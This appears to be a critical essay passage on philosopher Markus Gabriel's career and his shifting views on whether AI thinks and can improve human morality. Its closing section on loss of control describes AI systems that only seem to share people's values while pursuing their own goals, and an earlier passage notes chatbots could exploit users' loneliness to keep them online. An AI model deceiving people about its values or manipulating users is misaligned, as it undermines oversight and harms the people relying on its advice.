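Gabriel's directorship ended in 2024. The New Institute's *Factsheet* (2024), from that August, lists Katsman as the only academic director. In July the institute had invited applications for 2025–26 on the theme "Collapse as Transformation", but it later withdrew the call, with an apology to those who had already applied. The notice added to its *Open call* (2024) cites "institutional changes" and refers readers to a press release for the reason.

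The New Institute announced in a press release that its fellowships would end in the summer of 2025, by which time about 140 fellows would have worked there. It said it was ending them because they had only partly met its goals. Getting academics and practitioners to cooperate in new ways had proved difficult. This kind of research needed longer collaborations than a fellowship allows, and outstanding people often couldn't move to Hamburg for a year because of their families or jobs. Rickmers said he regretted not meeting the expectations he had raised.

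Rickmers (2026) was blunter in his farewell, *Founder's Statement*, where he wrote that the money spent had been out of proportion to the benefit to society. He took full responsibility for his own mistakes, but also complained that many scholars seemed to put their careers before a shared purpose, and that ideology or wishful thinking sometimes got in the way. He didn't single out Gabriel or anybody else.

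The founder's disappointment bears on Gabriel's ethics, though it is one man's judgement and a donor may expect faster results than the humanities can deliver. Gabriel had argued that moral progress depends on people from science, politics and business finding out together what to do. The institute brought such people together, with generous private funding and Gabriel as a director for two years, and in its own press release it described their cooperation as difficult. Moral facts could still exist, but the Hamburg experience gives little reason to be confident that institutes of this kind are a good way to discover them.

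### The advisory post in Kyoto

Since 2024 Gabriel has been senior global advisor to the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy, which the telecommunications company NTT and Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, founded in July 2023. Deguchi chairs the institute jointly with Jun Sawada, the chairman of NTT, and other companies have joined as supporting members. In its announcement, NTT (2023) said it wanted values to guide technology policy into the 2030s, when it expects its new optical networks to be in wide use. The institute's researchers are to draw on Western, Japanese and East Asian ideas.

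Gabriel's role seems to be largely public. He appeared with the two chairmen at the first Kyoto Conference in September 2025, where the heads of Hitachi, Ericsson and News Corp joined philosophers to discuss what a society should value. MIT's *The Nikkei and Asahi Shinbun feature Wiebke Denecke’s call for Social Renewal* (2025) puts the attendance at about 300, while *The 1st Kyoto Conference 2025* (2026), by Congrès Inc., which ran the venue, gives about 600. The day after the conference, Gabriel held a seminar on the social ontology of AI at the institute. He has also published an article on Deguchi's "WE-turn", the idea that the one who acts is always a "we", never an "I" alone.

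The institute's outlook may differ from Gabriel's. It promotes a "multilayered society of values", and NTT used the phrase "paraconsistent world" in its announcement. Paraconsistent logic allows some contradictions to be true without making everything true. Graham Priest, its best-known defender and Gabriel's opponent on whether the world exists, was one of the institute's first associate directors.

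Gabriel can accept much diversity, since many ways of life may be compatible with the same moral facts. But people in one tradition might believe that children must obey their parents in choosing a spouse, while people in another believe they need not. A paraconsistent philosopher might accept both beliefs, but a moral realist of Gabriel's kind would normally have to say that at least one is wrong.

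### Ethical capitalism

Gabriel proposes what he calls ethical capitalism, in which companies profit by finding out what is morally right and doing it. He published a book about it in Japanese in 2024 and a German one, *Gutes Tun*, the same year. The English edition, *Doing Good: How Ethical Capitalism Can Save Liberal Democracy*, followed in 2026.

Gabriel described the threats to democracy in a lecture in Tokyo three days after the Kyoto Conference opened. According to Dawn's *‘Ethical Capitalism’ needed in modern world* (2025), he warned that "authoritarian capitalism" was on its way. In its demagogic form, a populist leader takes over a liberal democracy from within. Some people see a bureaucratic form in China, but Gabriel disagrees because he doesn't think China is capitalist. He also described a "neo-illiberalism" that suppresses labour, appeals to ethnic nationalism and hands out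 favours to clients.

Gabriel then argued that Adam Smith supported his view. Smith used the image of an invisible hand to describe how people pursuing their own interests can end up benefiting everyone. Gabriel said it was a mistake to treat this as a mathematical law of markets, and that the invisible hand was really an example of sympathy. Smith did write an earlier book on moral feeling, with sympathy at its centre, but the invisible hand is a poor example of it. In *The Wealth of Nations* it guides a merchant who "intends only his own gain", and in the earlier book it leads the rich to share with the poor in spite of their selfishness. In both passages nobody was aiming at the good result, whereas Gabriel wants companies to aim at it.

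His example in Tokyo was whether to prioritize renewable energy or fossil fuels. He urged his audience to lead in values as well as in markets. An energy company that takes this advice might decide that it ought to build wind farms. If wind is cheaper, the company does well, but a competitor with no interest in ethics would have built the same wind farms. The proposal makes a difference only where gas is more profitable. There the ethical company has to hope that customers, investors or good employees will reward it. Some will, but wind farms and gas plants produce the same electricity, and a rival that sells it for less can take the company's customers.

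In its review of the English edition, *Doing Good* (2026), The Irish Times praised the book's "provocative and original agenda" but considered it a critical weakness that too many of the proposals are implausible. It also described Gabriel as emphatic that further upheaval is not the answer to the disruption societies already face. This makes the energy case harder for him, because if competition and private ownership stay roughly as they are, so will the pressure on the ethical company.

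The usual remedy is a law, such as a carbon tax, that makes gas more expensive for everybody. It works on companies whether or not their directors have any moral insight. Gabriel could fairly reply that somebody has to want the law first, and that voters and politicians who see no moral question in energy policy will never pass it. That is a reasonable defence of teaching ethics to citizens, but it gives companies less reason to think that doing right will be profitable.

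## What he has said about artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

Gabriel now argues that artificial intelligence can help people and companies find out what is morally right. In 2018 he denied that machines could think, and in 2023 he still regarded the idea of a morally superior machine as dangerous. He began to change his mind about what AI could do for ethics in 2024, and by 2025 he had also changed his mind about whether it thinks.

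### Why only living things could think

The title of *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018), published in English as *The Meaning of Thought* (2020), is a pun. *Sinn* means both "meaning" and "sense", and Gabriel holds that thinking is a sense through which we perceive thoughts, as we perceive colours and shapes through sight. He uses "thought" as Frege did, for something true or false that different people can grasp, such as that Porto lies north of Lisbon. We can get thoughts wrong, just as we can misjudge a colour.

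In 2018 Gabriel believed that only living things could think. He gave a short version of the argument in *Porque precisamos, afinal, de uma ética da inteligência artificial?* (2025), the lecture that opened the academic year at the University of Porto. He calls the position "biological externalism". Externalists hold that the meaning of a word depends partly on what it refers to, not only on what speakers have in mind.

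1. Words like "thinking" and "intelligent" refer to something real, and people have been talking about it for hundreds of thousands of years.
2. All that time, they were talking about living things.
3. Such a word applies only to things of the same nature as the ones it has always referred to. "Water", for example, refers to H2O, and a clear liquid with a different chemistry would not be water however much it tasted like it.
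4. Computers are not alive.
5. So computers do not think, and people who call them intelligent are stretching the word, as they do when they speak of the leg of a table.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Chemists discovered what all samples of water have in common, and it explains how water behaves. Nobody has made a comparable discovery about intelligence, and the first things people called intelligent may just happen to have been alive. People first spoke of flying when only animals flew, and they were right to use the same word for aeroplanes. Gabriel would have to show that "intelligent" works like "water" rather than like "flying".

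He also argued from the difference between a map and a territory. No trees or mushrooms grow in a digital model of the Black Forest, and likewise a computer model of thinking does not think. The best objection came from the philosopher Zed Adams, who in 2021 pointed out to him the example of Madurodam, a park of miniature cities in The Hague. Madurodam can flood in the same sense that The Hague can, and a model aircraft is an aircraft. Some models are therefore real examples of what they model, and we cannot tell from the comparison with maps whether a chess program is one of them.

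Gabriel could have answered with his own definition of intelligence, the ability to solve a given problem in a finite time. One can argue that only living things have problems, because only they have to survive. The American philosopher John Haugeland said that computers "don't give a damn". A chess program does not care whether it wins, so the problem it solves is a problem for the people who use it. This argument is better than the one from language because it identifies something that computers lack. But it isn't obvious that a solver has to care. A bored student with no interest in passing an exam can still solve the equations. Gabriel could say that the student at least cares about other things, but then he would have to explain how caring about them contributes to solving the equations.

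### From human judgement to a moral research tool

Gabriel used a version of this answer in *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI* ("Value and the Human Being in the Ethics of AI"), a 2023 chapter for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. He wrote that AI systems are not intelligent in themselves, since nothing inside them serves to keep them in existence. They do not build their own chips or power stations, and they solve problems only in what he calls the human context, where people make and use them. He added that this does not make them unintelligent, only dependent on us for their intelligence. This position is already milder than his 2018 argument.

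This is why he made the interaction between humans and machines the subject of AI ethics. If a system's intelligence depends on how it is used, we should ask which patterns people should look for with it and what they should do with the results. Much of the chapter concerns war. Gabriel had no objection to AI weapons as such, and thought it would be good if they could one day decide the outcome of a justified war largely without soldiers. He worried about who would own them, and about systems that learn from biased data to attack one group of people and spare another.

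He rejected the idea of machines as moral judges. He granted that they can judge more consistently than people, but thought this consistency would block moral progress, which requires people to change the values they apply. He also thought that no one could teach a machine ethics by feeding it data, because data at best show which values people hold, not whether those values are right. He concluded that we must never hand over our ethics to non-human agents.

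A year later, at the DLD technology conference in Munich, he made a more hopeful proposal, calling for people to cooperate in building an AI system that would study and improve human moral thinking. According to DLD's summary of the talk, *The New Ethics of AI* (2024), he expected it to lead to "novel, morally relevant insight" into who we ought to become. He has also announced a book with the same title.

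He was proposing AI as a research tool rather than a judge, so he could still refuse to delegate ethics to machines. But he now expected a machine to produce new moral insight, which he had previously said machines would hinder. According to the same summary, AI "may not truly be intelligent like humans". He seems to have become optimistic about AI and morality before he decided that AI thinks, so the later change can't explain his optimism.

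### "These things think"

On 23 June 2025 Gabriel discussed AI with the novelist Daniel Kehlmann at *My Algorithm and Me*, an event at the phil.COLOGNE philosophy festival in Cologne. According to Das Goetheanum, an anthroposophical weekly, he began with the old point that a simulation of something isn't the thing itself, remarking that it isn't relaxing to point at a Mediterranean beach on a map. But he suspected that thinking was different, saying, "These things think." Both men denied that AI is conscious.

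In Porto that autumn he said he had revised his earlier position. He now accepted the objection from Madurodam and model aircraft, and he no longer thought that his appeal to life settled anything. Even if only living things can think, nobody has shown that life must consist of cells, and some researchers regard certain computer simulations as alive. The dispute about real and simulated intelligence would start again as a dispute about real and simulated life.

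He then offered a positive argument that AI systems think. Frege's thoughts, he says, are what we now call information, so a system that processes information is dealing with thoughts. On this view, human beings and AI systems are "fellow travellers" in the same logical space. Gabriel keeps his 2018 idea that thinkers are in touch with thoughts, but drops the requirement that they be alive. By itself, however, this argument would also count a pocket calculator as a thinker, so he needs his further claim that neural networks find patterns and analogies in much the way people do. That claim is a more promising reason to count AI systems as thinkers, though it depends on how close the resemblance is.

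### *Ethische Intelligenz*

This change led to the book *Ethische Intelligenz* ("Ethical Intelligence"), published in February 2026. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2026) printed a long extract on 26 January, in which Gabriel explains why he thinks AI that predicts words can improve people.

A language model learns from a vast amount of text which words are likely to follow which. Phones have long done something similar. If a German types "Mfg", the phone suggests *Mit freundlichen Grüßen* ("kind regards"). Ned Block, an American philosopher of mind, therefore describes language models as autocomplete on steroids.

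Gabriel thinks Block overlooks how much the text contains. When a couple argue about who should take out the rubbish, they are always also expressing how they feel. A person's choice of words, grammatical mistakes and unfinished sentences reveal something too, often without the person knowing it. He considers this the main function of human language, and naming things a minor one that we share with other animals. The patterns in our writing are therefore partly patterns of feeling, and a system that is very good at finding patterns in writing will find those too. In his profile of Gabriel, Lüber adds that a model converts a whole book into a mathematical "space of meaning", in which it can find analogies that go beyond the stated facts.

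Users then supply more material by asking chatbots for advice about their relationships, correcting the answers and asking again. Gabriel says AI is turning from a system of knowledge into an emotional intelligence because the advice keeps getting better. In Porto he dated this "emotional turn" to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI presented GPT-4o and Sam Altman, the company's head, posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

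In Gabriel's view, ethics begins with the ability to express a feeling, which people need before they can judge whether to act on it. People who are always losing their temper have to learn restraint, and those who are afraid to mention their own needs have to learn to speak up. If AI can help people see what they feel, it can help them with this. He concludes that we can and should build AI systems that improve us morally. He calls this "ethical AI", as opposed to an "ethics of AI" made up of rules imposed from outside.

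The first half of the argument is plausible, because what people write contains a great deal of evidence about their moods, and a model can use it without feeling anything. But Gabriel also says that today's models know us better than all psychotherapists, pastoral counsellors, neuroscientists and social scientists put together, and he offers no comparison to support this. He also makes the learning sound more personal than it is. In Porto he said that a conversation with ChatGPT changes the state of the neural network, but a conversation normally changes only the text the model is working from. The network stays the same until the company trains it again.

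The second half of the argument has a larger gap, because skill at reading feelings does not make someone a good adviser, as confidence tricksters show. Gabriel himself observes that chatbots always encourage users to keep talking. A company that wants people to stay online can use knowledge of their loneliness to keep them there as easily as to educate them morally.

In the Porto lecture, Gabriel also explains where the morality would come from. He says some moral facts are obvious, such as that you should put down your beer and save a baby drowning in shallow water. AI agents would look for patterns in how people behave and work from the obvious cases towards answers to complex ones, such as trade-offs in war. They would make fallible recommendations, and people would think about them and act. Gabriel calls such systems "AlphaBuddha" and has founded a start-up that works on them.

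The usual objection is that one can't infer what people ought to do from data about what they do. Gabriel replies that human behaviour is already full of moral judgements, because we are social mammals and none of us would have survived infancy if adults had not cared for us. This shows that the data contain moral judgements, but not which of them are true. Data from a slave-owning society would be full of judgements in favour of slavery, and the abolitionists' judgements would look like errors. Gabriel had raised much the same difficulty in 2023.

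### A European centre for ethical AI

Gabriel hopes the right businesses will build the right systems, as his ethical capitalism requires. He proposes a European "centre for ethical AI innovation", comparable to the European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending institution. It would invest in companies that see ethics as an opportunity for innovation. These companies would also need computing power, shared data storage, test laboratories, partners abroad and an attractive European market. He suggests alliances with countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and Canada, and a separate funding programme for start-ups. One product he has in mind is a social network designed on ethical principles from the start, as an alternative to today's "disinformation platforms".

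The extract doesn't give a budget for the centre or a test for deciding which companies deserve its money. The lack of a test matters more, since almost any AI company will say it takes ethics seriously. Gabriel's earlier white paper on certification was more useful on this point because it at least set out what an inspector should examine.

### Does the new view contradict the old one?

In the 2026 extract, Gabriel says that philosophers who set limits AI will supposedly never cross look desperate. He had set such limits himself. In 2018 he said that AI would never think, and in 2023 he wrote that a subjective perspective on experience could never be translated into digital data. Yet in the 2026 extract he also says that AI models can only digitally simulate the way people mirror one another's feelings through touch, eye contact and bodily sensation.

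Gabriel's current view of thinking plainly contradicts his 2018 book, and he acknowledges this. In *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, a commentary from August 2026, Thorsten Jelinek reports that Gabriel now calls the defender of the old view the "previous Markus". According to Jelinek, Gabriel now says that language models think without being conscious. His remark about simulated mirroring is consistent with the 2018 book. It is also consistent with his new view if sharing a feeling requires consciousness and thinking does not.

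This causes a problem for his ethics, however. In 2023 he held that moral thinking depends on our being vulnerable, mortal creatures who can feel with others. If he still believes this, a machine that only simulates feelings lacks something essential to moral thinking, however well it detects ours. If he doesn't, he has changed his mind about what morality is as well as about what machines can do. He could avoid the choice by saying that machines only find patterns and people make the moral judgements, but then it is harder to see why he expects so much from machines.

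### The debates of 2026

Gabriel returned to the Cologne festival twice in June 2026 because of the book. On 8 June he presented it at an event hosted by Alexander Görlach. phil.COLOGNE (2026) summarised his argument as a case for AI agents that understand our values and so contribute to moral progress and economic growth. On 12 June he joined a panel that included less hopeful writers, among them Rainer Mühlhoff, who wrote a book on AI and the new fascism, and the science journalist Sibylle Anderl, who distrusts the comfort that progress brings. phil.COLOGNE's *The Long Night of Artificial Intelligence* lists Gabriel as the speaker on morality.

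In *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* (2026), Christian Bos reported for the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* on a three-hour festival debate about AI. According to the headline, Gabriel called Kant an imbecile and wants to leave moral questions to AI. That would completely reverse his 2023 position. It also goes beyond what he said in Porto, where he quoted Kant with approval and said people should reflect on the machine's recommendations before acting.

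In October he was due to join David Gunkel in Bonn to discuss what language models want from us. The Center for Science and Thought's announcement, *Che vuoi?*, contrasts their ideas of AI as a mirror. For Gunkel, language models show us how language and authorship have always worked, while for Gabriel they are a "magical mirror" of our emotional relation to ourselves. In December the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* published Joachim Frank's interview with him, *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*. The headline quotes him as saying that AI systems are so much more efficient than humans that we cannot catch up. According to its summary, he also discusses what limits the technology should have.

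The press digest Perlentaucher (2026) described the book as rather optimistic. It also summarised an interview with *Die Welt* in which Gabriel argued for an ethical capitalism that forces us to be good. This is odd, since he said in Porto that moral facts appeal to our freedom. Jelinek is sympathetic to the new position but objects that recognising what is morally relevant does not give a system the authority to decide. A machine can't answer for the consequences of its advice, so the people who use it must be able to see and challenge its assumptions.

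### Loss of control

Gabriel has discussed the possibility that people could lose control of AI, but he does not treat it as the main problem. In a 2023 footnote he criticised Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* is about the dangers of superhuman AI, for describing futuristic systems while ignoring the real ones. In Porto he discussed the worry at greater length, comparing it to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom keeps cleaning until it floods the house. People might likewise build systems that seem to share their values but pursue goals of their own. He called this concern the "Terminator" wave of AI ethics. A second wave deals with present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He presented his own idea of ethical intelligence as a third, in which AI is not primarily a source of risk.

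Gabriel thinks the computer scientist Stuart Russell has the best-developed answer to the first worry, a machine that learns people's values by interacting with them and adapts to them. But Gabriel also wants machines to improve our values, which makes the worry more serious. If an assistant only seems to share our values, we may notice when it does something we think is wrong, but we are less likely to notice if we have been taking its advice about what is wrong.

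His own remarks support this. In Cologne in 2025 he said that AI would become dangerous if thinking turned out not to need a living body, and a few months later he no longer held that it needed one. Yet in the 2026 extract he writes that the goal is to be able to shape AI, not to control it. He also says that nothing and nobody can now stop its development, and that regulation is still worth having but won't change this. He seems to think people can steer the development of AI even though they can't stop it, but he does not say what they should do if that fails.
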